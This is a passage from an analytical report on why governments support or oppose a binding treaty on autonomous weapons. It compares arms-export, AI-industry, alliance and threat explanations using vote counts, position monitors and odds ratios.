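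The figures on a binding instrument add up to 47, two more than the number of submissions, so at least two states must appear in more than one group. This happens because "yes, if there is consensus" and "not yet" are nearly the same answer. Canada, for example, accepted that a treaty was possible but said it was unclear which gaps in the law one would fill. A coder could reasonably call this conditional support, indecision or opposition. Almost every state that resists a treaty does so in these terms, so the number of opponents counted depends largely on how the coder classifies "not yet".

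The other limitation is that only 45 governments replied, under a quarter of the UN's members, and those that replied are likely to have stronger views than those that did not. Of the replies, 27 per cent opposed a treaty or called it premature. In early 2026, the monitor counted only 12 of 192 states, or 6 per cent, as opposed to one. Much of that gap probably comes from how the two counts treat "premature", and some from opponents being more eager to state their position.

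*The Future of Warfare* (2025), a Lieber Institute article by the Canadian law scholars Benjamin Perrin and Masoud Zamani, sorts states into groups instead of scoring them on separate points. It draws on statements in the First Committee and working papers in Geneva. Traditionalists, such as Israel, Russia and the United States, think existing law is enough. Prohibitionists, such as Serbia and Kiribati, want a treaty that bans all autonomous weapons. Dualists, such as Austria, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, France, Germany and Italy, want a treaty that bans some of these weapons and regulates the rest.

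The labels "prohibitionist" and "dualist" are convenient for summarising the debate, but they depend on definitions that the states do not share. Serbia, labelled prohibitionist, wants to ban systems that humans cannot control. France, labelled dualist, also wants to prohibit weapons that operate without human control and a responsible chain of command. The two might ban much the same weapons, and differ mainly in that France adds rules for weapons outside the ban. Kiribati, also labelled prohibitionist, wants to ban weapons that the presence of a person can trigger. Serbia's position may therefore be closer to France's than to Kiribati's, even though Serbia and Kiribati share a label.

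### Accepting the content but not the form

Perrin and Zamani define a dualist as a state that wants both two tiers and a treaty, so their scheme also has no category for a state that wants two tiers but no treaty. France and Germany illustrate the problem.

In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration in which states would affirm that humans should continue to make the ultimate decisions about lethal force. Both have since adopted the two-tier approach, which leaves open the form an agreement would take. In November 2025 both voted for the paragraph on future negotiations, but that vote did not show whether they want a treaty, because the expert group had agreed not to prejudge the nature of the instrument. Perrin and Zamani place both countries with the states that want a treaty, which overstates how clearly they had chosen, though the evidence does not show that they reject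 one.

Norway's 2024 submission stated explicitly that a prohibition has to be binding to mean anything, and that in this sense Norway supported a binding instrument to prohibit certain weapons. That commitment covers only the upper tier and leaves room for softer rules on the lower one, so the data may need more than one column for "form".

A government protecting its arms makers should care which weapons end up in the upper tier, whatever form the document takes, while one that worries about courts, inspections or being bound when rivals are not should care more about the form. Researchers cannot use a database that merges positions on these two issues to separate industrial motives from the others.

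### Counting statements in Geneva

Statements in the expert group are the most detailed source, and they also show how positions develop over time. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts the states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text. There were 46 at the end of 2025, another 26 joined at the March 2026 session, and four more in September brought the total to 76. Seventy of these states are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties.

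Some of that growth came from joint statements. At the March session, the African Group spoke for all its members that belong to the CCW. This is normal diplomatic practice, and small delegations often have no other way of being heard. But joining a group's statement takes less conviction than making one's own, and a coder who gives each member a full point counts one speech many times. The 76 states also endorsed versions of the text that were under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, when the last session began. If, as campaigners said, the opponents weakened the text over the following week, some of the 76 may like the final version less.

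Counting who speaks gives yet another result. Automated Decision Research recorded national or group statements by 49 countries in March 2026, and 26 of them spoke at least five times. Russia spoke most, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. Of the 26 most active countries, only 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had declared no position. The treaty's opponents are few but well represented in the drafting talks, so a measure based on the volume of debate would exaggerate their numbers as much as a roll call understates them.

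### The position monitor

The monitor combines these sources and sorts states by whether they support a binding instrument. Early in 2026 it listed 127 states in favour, 12 against and 53 undecided. By September, 130 were in favour.

That number includes every state that has expressed general support since the monitoring began, even if its position has since changed. Argentina's may have. In 2023 it reminded the First Committee that it had proposed, with other countries, a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Two years later it voted against the paragraph on future negotiations and abstained on the resolution as a whole.

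Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count taken halfway through the Review Conference in November 2026. Many of the monitor's 130 states have not joined the CCW. The 98 are 77 per cent of the CCW's 128 parties, a larger share than the 130, which are 67 per cent of the UN's 193 members. One reason may be that the 98 included states that were merely open to negotiating a treaty. Another is probably that governments with delegations in Geneva have had to form a view, while many outside the convention have never needed to.

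"Undecided" therefore covers at least two kinds of government. Some have said nothing, while others have spoken often, like the five active countries that spoke at least five times in March 2026 without declaring for or against a treaty. We can learn little from the silent governments. The others may be avoiding an answer on purpose, and a theory of industrial interest ought to explain their behavior.

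The campaign Stop Killer Robots keeps this count. It wants a treaty and gains from showing that most of the world agrees, so it may be tempted to read vague statements generously. Its publicity sometimes does. The headline about 161 states voting "against the machine" referred to a resolution whose main effect was to schedule consultations. The campaign's researchers are more careful. They distinguish support for a treaty from support for the Geneva text, and point out that some of the 76 had not explicitly backed a legal instrument.

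There are few outside checks on the campaign's monitor. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had backed binding negotiations, but reporters may well have got that figure from the campaign. De Silva de Alwis's coding is independent, and it found that 67 per cent of submissions favoured a binding instrument, against 66 per cent of the states in the monitor. The match is partly luck, since the monitor's total includes dozens of undecided states and the submissions come only from governments that chose to write. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the campaign inflates its numbers much. I would expect independent coders to disagree with the monitor most about which states are "undecided" or "against".

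### How the choice of measure changes the test

A country's measured position can depend on which vote is counted. Among twelve countries with large arms industries (the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Turkey, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom), five withheld support in the committee vote on the whole 2025 resolution. These were China, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States. At the same meeting, eight withheld support in the vote on the paragraph about future negotiations, the same five and India, Japan and South Korea.

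Most big producers voted with the majority the first time but not the second, so a researcher's conclusion about them depends on which vote is used. The second vote is a closer but still imperfect measure of whether a state wants binding rules, because the paragraph voted on left the form of the instrument open. The four western European producers voted yes both times.

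## Do countries with large arms and AI industries oppose binding rules?

Half of the ten largest arms exporters are on record as opposing a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, compared with about one in 26 of the remaining states. The gap is much smaller when we compare large exporters only with other large economies.

### Rosendorf's study

*Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), by the political scientist Ondřej Rosendorf, seems to be the only published statistical study of why governments take the positions they do on autonomous weapons. About 30 countries then wanted a pre-emptive ban. Rosendorf argued that a state favours a pre-emptive ban when it lacks the capacity or incentive to develop the weapon itself, and he tested this by comparing countries at one point in time.

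Countries with greater financial and technological capacities were less likely to support a ban, as the theory predicts. Countries with a strong humanitarian orientation or deep involvement in certain arms control regimes were more likely to support one. Democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support a ban than mixed regimes, which combine elections with authoritarian rule.

The monitor's current opponents fit the study's odd-looking result about regimes. Russia, Belarus and North Korea are autocracies, and the other nine are democracies, although some political scientists would not count India as one. Mixed regimes tend to be poorer than established democracies, so part of this result may reflect differences in capacity that the study's measures did not capture.

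Financial and technological capacity is broader than industry. Ireland is rich and has a large technology sector but makes few weapons, and it was one of the seven states that asked for a draft protocol in 2027. Rosendorf also studied support for a ban, which is much less popular than the binding instrument governments are now debating in Geneva. Because the study covers a single point in time, it cannot show whether countries turn against a ban after building up their capacities, as the theory implies.

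Rosendorf warned in the study's conclusion, as quoted in posts collected by the research-tracking service Altmetric, that it would be extremely hard to bring in the countries that matter most, including Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States, if campaigners kept insisting on prohibition. Five years later, the monitor still listed all four as opponents, even though the main proposal had softened from a full ban to the two-tier approach. That suggests they object to more than the prohibitions.

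In an earlier master's thesis, *Campaign to stop 'killer robots'* (2018), Rosendorf estimated governments' preferences from their statements and predicted the outcome of the talks with the median voter theorem. The theorem holds that the middle preference wins under majority voting, so the prediction is probably too optimistic for talks that run on consensus. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, describes how a majority can start negotiations under the convention. If at least 65 parties agree to a written proposal for a new protocol, the UN must convene a negotiating conference. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text. A majority could therefore perhaps have opened talks without the producers' consent, but it could not have made them join the resulting treaty.

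There appears to be no later regression on governments' positions. Rosendorf's subsequent papers, listed in *Publications by Dr Ondřej Rosendorf* from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, mostly concern public opinion. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes a newer survey experiment on public opinion in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

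### Setting exporters against opponents

A simple test of the industrial explanation compares a list of opponents with a list of producers. *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) lists the monitor's 12 opponents: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The monitor records views on a binding instrument, which need not be the total ban that the title implies. The number of opponents has hardly changed. *The Political Landscape* (2025) also gave 12 in April 2025, and *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), published on the day the Review Conference opened, reported the campaign's figure as about a dozen.

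The usual source for producers is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which ranks countries by the volume of major arms they deliver abroad. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten largest exporters in 2021–25 as the United States, France, Russia, Germany, China, Italy, Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Spain. The table below is this report's own calculation from the two lists.

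| | Opposed | Not opposed | Total | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten largest arms exporters** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| **All other states** | 7 | 175 | 182 | 4% |

Five of the top ten exporters oppose binding rules, compared with 7 of the other 182 states. The odds of opposing are therefore 1 among the top ten and 0.04 among the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 25, where 1 would mean no association. If the 12 opponents were spread at random among the 192 states, five or more would land in the top ten about once in 12,000 tries.

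The association is real, but its size is very uncertain because there are so few opponents. A conventional 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to about 107. Reclassifying a single country also changes the estimate. The United Kingdom is on the monitor's list of opponents, yet it voted in November 2025 for the UN paragraph on future negotiations. Counting it as a non-opponent would lower the odds ratio to 17. China is not on the list but has abstained on every resolution, and counting it as an opponent would raise the ratio to 38.

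"Not opposed" is also a loose category, since it includes every state that the monitor lists as undecided. SIPRI (2025) found that governments weigh many considerations in forming a position but rarely voice them in the talks, so the debate falsely appears to be a simple choice for or against a treaty. Stop Killer Robots attached a similar warning to its summaries of what governments wrote in 2024. The monitor's list therefore identifies open opponents quite well but probably misses producers that keep their opposition private.

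### Does the result depend on the measure of industry?

The choice of ten exporters is arbitrary. The same calculation for other groups, again against the monitor's 12 opponents, gives these results:

| Group | Opposed in the group | Opposed among other states | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest arms exporters | 2 of 5 (40%) | 10 of 187 (5%) | 12 |
| Ten largest arms exporters | 5 of 10 (50%) | 7 of 182 (4%) | 25 |
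| 25 largest arms exporters | 7 of 25 (28%) | 5 of 167 (3%) | 13 |
| Heavy investors in autonomous weapons, 2020 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 7 of 186 (4%) | 128 |
| Makers of a notable AI model, 2025 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 9 of 186 (5%) | 20 |

All the odds ratios are well above 1. But among the top ten exporters, larger exporters are no more likely to oppose a treaty. The five opponents rank 1st, 3rd, 7th, 8th and 9th, and the other five rank 2nd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 10th, so the two groups have almost the same average rank.

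This may be because SIPRI's ranking covers the wrong products. Weapons such as combat aircraft, warships and tanks dominate its figures, and most of these have crews. A two-tier treaty would barely affect a piloted French fighter jet. A better measure would cover only weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, but nobody publishes such a ranking.

SIPRI's figures on orders for delivery after 2025 offer a rough substitute. Of the seven types of weapon that George and colleagues list, land-based air-defence systems are the most likely to work autonomously, since crews may have only seconds to react to a missile. All five opponents in the top ten have at least 17 such systems on order or close to being ordered, and Israel has the most, at least 78. Of the other five, Germany has at least 66 and the rest have 14 or fewer. None of the other six types of weapon separates the two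 groups nearly as well.

I would not put much weight on this. With seven types, one might fit by luck, and most proposals would allow air defence against missiles, subject to some rules. But it fits the idea that a government cares about how a rule would affect its particular products, not how many weapons it sells in total.

Human Rights Watch provided a more direct measure in 2020 by naming six states that were investing heavily in autonomous weapons: China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but China are among the 12 opponents, which gives the odds ratio of 128 in the table. This measure fits best, but perhaps because of how Human Rights Watch chose the states. It campaigns for a treaty and may have paid most attention to the weapons programmes of governments that were already resisting one. It also said that Australia, Turkey and other countries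 were investing, but not how much spending counts as heavy.

### AI industries

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts "notable" AI models by country. In 2025 the United States produced 50, China 30, South Korea five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each. If Hong Kong is counted with China, six countries produced notable models, and three of them (the United States, South Korea and the United Kingdom) oppose a treaty. The odds ratio for opposing a treaty, comparing countries that produced a notable model with those that did not, is about 20.

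The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for reasons such as advanced performance or frequent citation, and a model counts for every country where one of its authors works. The chart covers only selected places, and their counts add up to 89. The survey gives 95 notable models for the year, so at least six came from elsewhere or had no recorded country. France, Canada and the United Kingdom are in the group because of one model each. A threshold of two models would leave three countries in the group, two of them opponents.

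A bigger problem is that five of the six countries are also among the ten largest arms exporters. The sixth, Canada, does not oppose a treaty. Among the ten exporters, three of the five with a notable model oppose a treaty, as do two of the five without one. That is a difference of one country, so these figures are not good evidence that AI industries have an effect of their own. Russia and Israel firmly oppose a treaty but do not appear on the chart.

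SIPRI's 2016 working paper *Mapping the Innovation* reported that several delegations in Geneva worried that a protocol would hold back civilian innovation. Canada's case alone cannot show whether that worry affects a country's position.

Civilian AI is also harder to turn into weapons than many people assume, according to Verbruggen (2019) in *The Role of Civilian Innovation*. Campaigners who call a ban urgent and sceptics who call it unworkable both cite easy conversion as a reason, but research on technology transfer led Verbruggen to doubt that conversion is easy. Civilian and defence companies do business differently, people in the two industries have few social ties, and habits of innovation that succeed in one do not carry over well to the other. Many civilian engineers also refuse to work with the military. Even when a company is willing, defence engineers still have to adapt its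 technology to military standards and develop the purely military uses of autonomy themselves.

So a country can have excellent AI laboratories and still give up very little by joining a weapons treaty. In the earlier model, a lead in chatbots raises C, what a country gives up by accepting a rule, only if someone there is using the technology to build weapons or officials expect that someone will.

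Verbruggen's argument now fits some countries better than others. It describes obstacles between separate industries, but a review by IORW, a Utrecht University project on remote warfare, notes that the line between public and private is blurred in China, and that most research has looked at the United States. War also seems to lower the obstacles. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots was reporting autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine, which does not appear in Stanford's chart and ranks only 21st among arms exporters. This is consistent with Verbruggen's main point, since need appears to matter more than a strong civilian sector. A count of AI models will therefore miss some of the countries with the most to lose from a treaty.

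### Exporters that do not oppose a treaty

France, Germany, China, Italy and Spain are the only top-ten arms exporters not on the monitor's list of treaty opponents. Together they account for 28.5 per cent of world arms exports. The five opponents in the top ten export more in total, but only because the United States accounts for 42 per cent of world exports. The other four account for 17.6 per cent.

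Turkey (11th), Norway (13th), Belgium (23rd) and Brazil (24th), which are further down SIPRI's ranking, are not on the list of opponents either. Jurist reported that Belgium and Brazil helped to lead the call for a protocol. Between 2016–20 and 2021–25, arms exports grew by 122 per cent in Turkey, 157 per cent in Italy and 349 per cent in Norway, but none of the three became an open opponent. Governments may take longer than that to adjust, but if exports drove positions, we would expect at least one of the three to have hardened its position.

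China and Turkey are probably the least surprising of these cases. Both abstained on the 2025 resolution, so their absence from the list may only mean that they have avoided a clear statement. France and Germany are harder to explain, because they have publicly moved towards negotiations. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, notes that in 2025 the two joined 12 other NATO members and a group led by Brazil in declaring the Geneva text ready for negotiation.

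The most likely reason is that the proposed rules would require them to give up little. The text they endorsed did not prohibit weapons that target people. France (2024), in its submission to the UN, suggested legal reviews, risk assessments, safeguards against failure and misuse, and training for commanders and operators for weapons outside its proposed prohibition. A company that sells advanced weapons to European governments probably does most of this already, though smaller competitors might find it harder. If few French products fall into the prohibited group, France can support both the prohibition and the rules for other weapons with little effect on its industry. Germany's large air-defence exports would be safe for the same reason.

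This explanation makes the French position a weaker counterexample to the industrial theory than it first seems. The theory predicts that producers will resist rules that hurt them, and France helped write rules that mostly would not. A proposal to remove a successful French or German product from the market would be a real test of the theory.

Some French politicians think the government has not gone far enough. A report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, discusses a proposed resolution in favour of opening negotiations and adopting legally binding prohibitions and regulations. The proposal also invites France and the EU to take a clear position on meaningful human control over lethal force, which suggests that its sponsors find the existing position unclear.

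The best comparison for France is the United Kingdom. Both have nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and each produced one notable AI model in 2025. France exports almost three times as many arms, so on the industrial theory it should be more reluctant. Yet France joined the 2025 statement. The United Kingdom did not, although it has repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum. SIPRI's data show that the two also differ in where they get their weapons. The United Kingdom was the 13th-largest arms importer in 2021–25 and bought 85 per cent of its imports from the United States, while France is not among the 40 largest importers.

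### Opponents that export little

Seven of the 12 countries that oppose binding rules are outside the top ten arms exporters. Poland ranks 14th and Australia 22nd, and Belarus, Estonia, India, Japan and North Korea are not in the top 25. Poland ranks that high only because of the war in Ukraine, which received 94 per cent of Poland's arms exports. Those exports had been close to zero in the previous five years.

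Some of these countries have larger arms industries than their exports suggest. India and Japan both make a good deal of equipment for their own forces, and Japan restricted arms exports for decades. A ranking by exports treats such countries as if they had almost no arms industry, although a treaty would still burden their defence ministries and suppliers. North Korea's industry also mainly supplies its own army, and outsiders know little about what it sells. A ranking by total production would probably correct some of these wrong predictions, but not the one for Estonia.

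But many of the countries that oppose a treaty are also large arms importers. SIPRI's ten largest importers in 2021–25 were Ukraine, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Pakistan, Japan, Poland, the United States, Kuwait and Australia. Five of these ten oppose a treaty, compared with seven of the other 182 states. The odds ratio is 25, the same as for exporters. Only the United States is also among the ten largest exporters.

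The exact match is a coincidence, but the result counts against an explanation based on jobs and sales, because importers have no sales to protect. Like the big exporters, India, Japan, Poland and Australia have expensive modern militaries, and they may not want a treaty to limit what those militaries can buy. That fits the realist view that countries acquire weapons and resist limits on them for the same reason, which is that they face threats. If the same is true of the exporters, their arms sales would be a side effect of being serious military powers.

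### Wealth, alliances and small numbers

Rich and large countries are more likely to have an arms industry, an AI industry, a strong army and a diplomatic service that takes clear positions. A simple check is to test whether size predicts opposition to a treaty as well as industry does. The G20 includes 19 countries, most of them among the world's largest economies, as well as the European Union and the African Union. Seven of the 19 oppose a treaty, compared with five of the other 173 states, an odds ratio of about 20. G20 membership thus predicts opposition about as well as making a notable AI model does, and almost as well as being a leading arms exporter.

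Comparing only G20 countries partly removes the effect of size. Eight of the 19 are top-ten arms exporters, and four of these eight are opponents (Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States). Three of the other 11 are also opponents (Australia, India and Japan). The odds ratio falls from 25 to 2.7, with a confidence interval from about 0.4 to 18, so these countries alone are not convincing evidence that exports matter.

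Holding size constant may hide part of any effect that industry has on positions, because a country usually needs a large economy to support a large arms industry. The true strength of the link between exports and opposition is probably somewhere between the two figures, but we can't determine where from these data.

The calculations treat each state as a separate piece of evidence, which is a problem because allies coordinate. In May 2025, at UN consultations in New York, Australia delivered a joint statement for 21 states (Permanent Mission of Australia, 2025). Six of them are on the monitor's list of opponents: Australia, Estonia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. France, Germany and Italy also joined, so these allies could agree on a text about the Geneva talks even though the monitor lists them differently on a treaty.

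Seven of the 12 opponents are the United States and its formal allies, and Israel is a close partner. Belarus and North Korea are allies of Russia. If allies influence one another, the list may represent closer to three independent decisions than 12, and the chance of one in 12,000 calculated earlier is much too small. But dependence on an ally does not determine a country's position. Japan, South Korea and Australia bought 85 to 95 per cent of their imported arms from the United States, but so did Norway, Italy and the Netherlands, which are not opponents.

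There are too few opponents for a regression to separate the effects of exports, income, alliances and threats. Under a common rule of thumb, which statisticians dispute, this type of model needs about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each factor, so 12 opponents allow only one factor. Rosendorf's study of support for a ban had somewhat more cases, with about 30 supporters, but it considered at least five characteristics of countries. A larger sample isn't available because the number of states is limited and most have no significant arms industry. Close comparisons between similar countries, such as France and the United Kingdom, will probably teach us more than another regression.

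## Do military doctrine, alliances and threats predict positions better than industry?

Estonia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, although it exports almost no arms and so, by the industrial theory, has little to lose from one. Military factors may explain such cases better. These are a country's doctrine (how its armed forces plan to fight and what commanders may leave to machines), its allies, and the enemies it fears. The fairest test is to find countries where one of these factors changed, or differs from a neighbour's, while industry stayed much the same.

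### The United States changed its vote but not its industry

The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, was not among the three opponents in 2024, and voted against it in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it also voted for a resolution on military AI in general in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. The 2025 resolution on military AI urged states to address the technology's opportunities and challenges, and authorised a three-day meeting in 2026, which seems unlikely to hurt any American company.

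The United States led the world in arms exports and AI models throughout, so its industry cannot explain the change. Its government changed when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", as quoted by Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he told officials to remove bureaucratic barriers and to use AI for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The strategy came two months after the vote, so it cannot have caused the vote and is at most a sign of the same outlook.

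American opposition to a treaty long predates this government, and doctrine can count as a predictor of it because the Pentagon wrote the relevant policy before the Geneva talks began. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons. It sets up a review process and requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) traces how American diplomats took this phrase to Geneva. In a 2018 working paper, the United States called the phrase flexible and argued that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. Delegates also presented two existing air-defence systems, Phalanx and Aegis, as models of how people and machines should share the work.

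A government with this doctrine can accept a text about good practice but will resist a list of forbidden weapons, and the United States has done roughly that. In 2023 it launched a Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary commitments that it invited other governments to endorse, and in November 2026 it still preferred guidance to binding rules. Doctrine therefore explains the constant part of the American position, but so does industry, and only the change of government explains the votes.

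### Few allies followed

The United States' change of vote in 2025 tested how far allies vote together. Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined it in voting no in the committee that year. None of its NATO allies did, and neither did Japan, South Korea or Australia, although all three buy most of their imported arms from the United States. The Baltic states and Romania moved the other way, from abstaining to voting yes.

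Israel is the exception. It abstained in 2023 and 2024, then joined the United States in voting no in 2025. Israel was already fighting in Gaza when it abstained in November 2023, so the war does not explain the timing. The two governments also vote together on subjects where Israel's arms makers have little at stake. At the same session of the Assembly, according to the United Nations, only Israel, Ukraine and the United States opposed a resolution on building confidence between states active in outer space.

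Alliances seem to affect how vocally a few close partners object to a treaty more than whether a country wants one. Israel opposed a treaty before 2025 and still does.

### Russia's loyalty to the consensus rule

Russia is the third-largest arms exporter and opposes a treaty, as the industrial theory predicts. But *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz 2026) reports that Russia also objects to non-binding rules, which the theory predicts less well. A government that only wanted to protect its manufacturers could sign a voluntary text and carry on as before, which is roughly the American approach.

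Russia also puts much effort into procedure. On the first day of the November 2026 conference, it blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The observers included the European Union and civil society groups. InternetUA's *США, росія й Ізраїль виступили проти переговорів про обмеження розвитку «роботів-убивць»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters and Euronews reports, adds that the dispute pushed delegates into informal discussions, and that on the Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to parts of the final report unrelated to the main issues. Bode and colleagues describe similar delays at two sessions in 2022.

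The political scientist Anna Nadibaidze, one of Bode's co-authors, attributes this behaviour to Russia's image of itself as a great power. In Creutz's summary of the argument, Russia cares most about its equal right to take part in the debate and about a world with several centres of power. The consensus rule gives it both, since no text can pass if Russia objects. Bode and colleagues, citing Nadibaidze, conclude that Russia would not take part in a forum where it could not block proposals.

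Russia's arms exports fell by almost two thirds between 2015–19 and 2020–24, according to SIPRI, but Russia's position did not soften. This is partial evidence against explaining its position by export sales, since the fall should then have led to some change. However, the industry itself had not shrunk, because its factories were busy supplying the war in Ukraine, and its main customer was now the defence ministry, which helps write Russia's negotiating instructions.

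Great-power identity is limited as a predictor because too many countries qualify. All five permanent members of the Security Council could claim it, yet France and China are not on the position monitor's list of treaty opponents. A preference for consensus is not unique to Russia either. Any outnumbered government has a reason to like a rule that lets one state stop the rest, and the United Kingdom also prefers to keep the subject in the CCW, which decides by consensus. Nadibaidze's account is most useful for explaining behaviour that a simple wish to block a treaty would not require, such as disputing who may attend the talks.

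### China would ban a weapon that nobody is likely to build

China has told the expert group that it supports a legal ban, and in 2016 it pointed to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. China's 2018 position paper, quoted by Bode and colleagues, shows what the ban would cover by listing five essential features of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon must carry a lethal payload, act without human control during the entire task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and be able to learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

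A drone that flies to an area, picks out a tank and attacks it without anyone approving the strike is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. China's definition requires five features together, so it excludes the drone if its operator can call it off, if the drone attacks only tanks, or if its software stays the same from one mission to the next. A weapon with all five features could not be recalled and would attack indiscriminately, which the laws of war already forbid.

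China's 2022 working paper is less extreme. According to Creutz, it accepts the two-tier approach in principle and supports a binding instrument when conditions are "mature" and states agree on what the rules would cover. States are far from agreeing, so this support commits China to very little.

Bode and colleagues think China supports a ban partly out of fear of the United States. Chinese analysts watched American forces defeat Iraq in 1991 and use drones across the Middle East after 2001, and many concluded that the United States was ahead in these technologies. A ban could hold it back. Realists would expect China to seek limits on what its rival does best, and to lose interest as it catches up. Bode and colleagues, who attended the Geneva meetings, did observe that the Chinese delegation showed no clear urgency about a treaty.

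The problem with this explanation is that a ban on weapons with all five features would not restrict the United States either, because the American military has no use for a weapon it cannot stop. In the earlier model, China would give up nothing (C = 0) and gain nothing (r × H = 0). The proposal makes more sense as a way for China to look responsible without giving anything up, which is closer to Creutz's reading. It may also have been an opening bid from a government that had not yet decided what it wanted.

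### Similar arsenals, different statements

China, Russia and the United States differ less in what they build than in what they tell other governments. According to Bode and colleagues, China has several loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. These can reportedly fly by themselves and locate and identify targets. Russia claims to have used loitering munitions in Syria. The United States is the largest spender on the technologies behind autonomous weapons. Yet China says it wants a ban, the United States wants guidance, and Russia wants no new rules.

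China's practice has since moved further from its statements. Hiebert reports that Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022 and found prototypes of AI that could pilot combat vehicles, track ships, and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

Russia's statements contradict each other and its practice. Its delegates say that autonomous weapons are a speculative matter for the future and that the debate should exclude existing systems, but they also cite experience with existing systems to argue that autonomy makes weapons precise.

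Practice is therefore a better guide than declared positions for predicting which countries would accept a rule that removes weapons they already have, and by that measure China belongs with the opponents. Bode and colleagues argue that practice also creates rules, because each new system changes how much human control armies regard as normal. Operators of air-defence systems often have only a few moments to veto the system's proposed action, a standard that no government negotiated.

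However, outsiders often cannot tell how a country uses autonomous weapons. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating soldiers without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone cannot attack unless an operator pushes a button. Both statements could be true of the same drone in different modes. A researcher ranking countries by their actual use of autonomous weapons would face this problem repeatedly.

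### Israel and India

Israel is a clear case of a country under threat that refuses limits. Its adversaries include Iran and armed groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas that cannot join treaties, so a treaty would restrain only a small part of the threat it faces. But Israel is also the seventh-largest arms exporter, so threat and industry both predict its opposition, and nothing in its record since 2023 helps distinguish the two explanations.

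India is more informative because it exports few major arms. It has fought both of its main rivals, China in a deadly border clash in 2020 and Pakistan over four days in May 2025. Both sides used drones in the fighting with Pakistan. China's definition of autonomous weapons would leave China's own arsenal almost untouched, so India has good reason to doubt that a treaty would protect it from China.

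Threat alone does not make governments refuse limits on autonomous weapons. Pakistan surely fears India as much as India fears Pakistan, yet India refuses limits and Pakistan was one of the first governments to call for a ban, in 2013. The difference probably lies in which country expects to be ahead. Pakistan is the weaker rival and would struggle to match Indian spending on these weapons, so it gains from a rule that stops the race early.

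India's votes do not follow the level of threat either, since it finished moving from no to yes in November 2025, six months after the fighting with Pakistan.

A better measure of industry might also have predicted India's position. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) lists India, China, Iran, Israel and Turkey as investing heavily in autonomous weapons. But the organisation chose these five from the states that had not supported the 2023 resolution, so the list is no better a test of whether industry predicts positions than its 2020 list.

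### Russia's neighbours and the landmine treaty

The best natural experiment on how threats affect state positions involves an older weapon, the anti-personnel landmine. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make or stockpile these mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined by 2005, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all five withdrew, the Baltic states in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a country at war cannot withdraw under its terms until the war ends.

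Mine makers protecting their sales cannot have caused these withdrawals, because the treaty had banned production for years and the five states had no such companies. The five governments withdrew because their fear of Russia had grown, even though this did some damage to their reputations.

If the same fear decided positions on autonomous weapons, these countries should resist a treaty on those too. Creutz suggests that it does, and thinks the Baltic states, Poland and Romania have abstained at the UN in order to keep all their options open against Russia. As their changing votes suggest, that is at best part of the reason. Besides, seven European countries other than Belarus, Russia's ally, share a land border with Russia, counting the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, and their positions vary a great deal:

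| Country | Landmine treaty | Opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons (monitor) | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Member | No | Wants a binding ban on some weapons |
| Finland | Left, January 2026 | No | Supports two tiers, unclear on a treaty |
| Estonia | Left, December 2025 | Yes | Voted for the 2025 paragraph on future negotiations |
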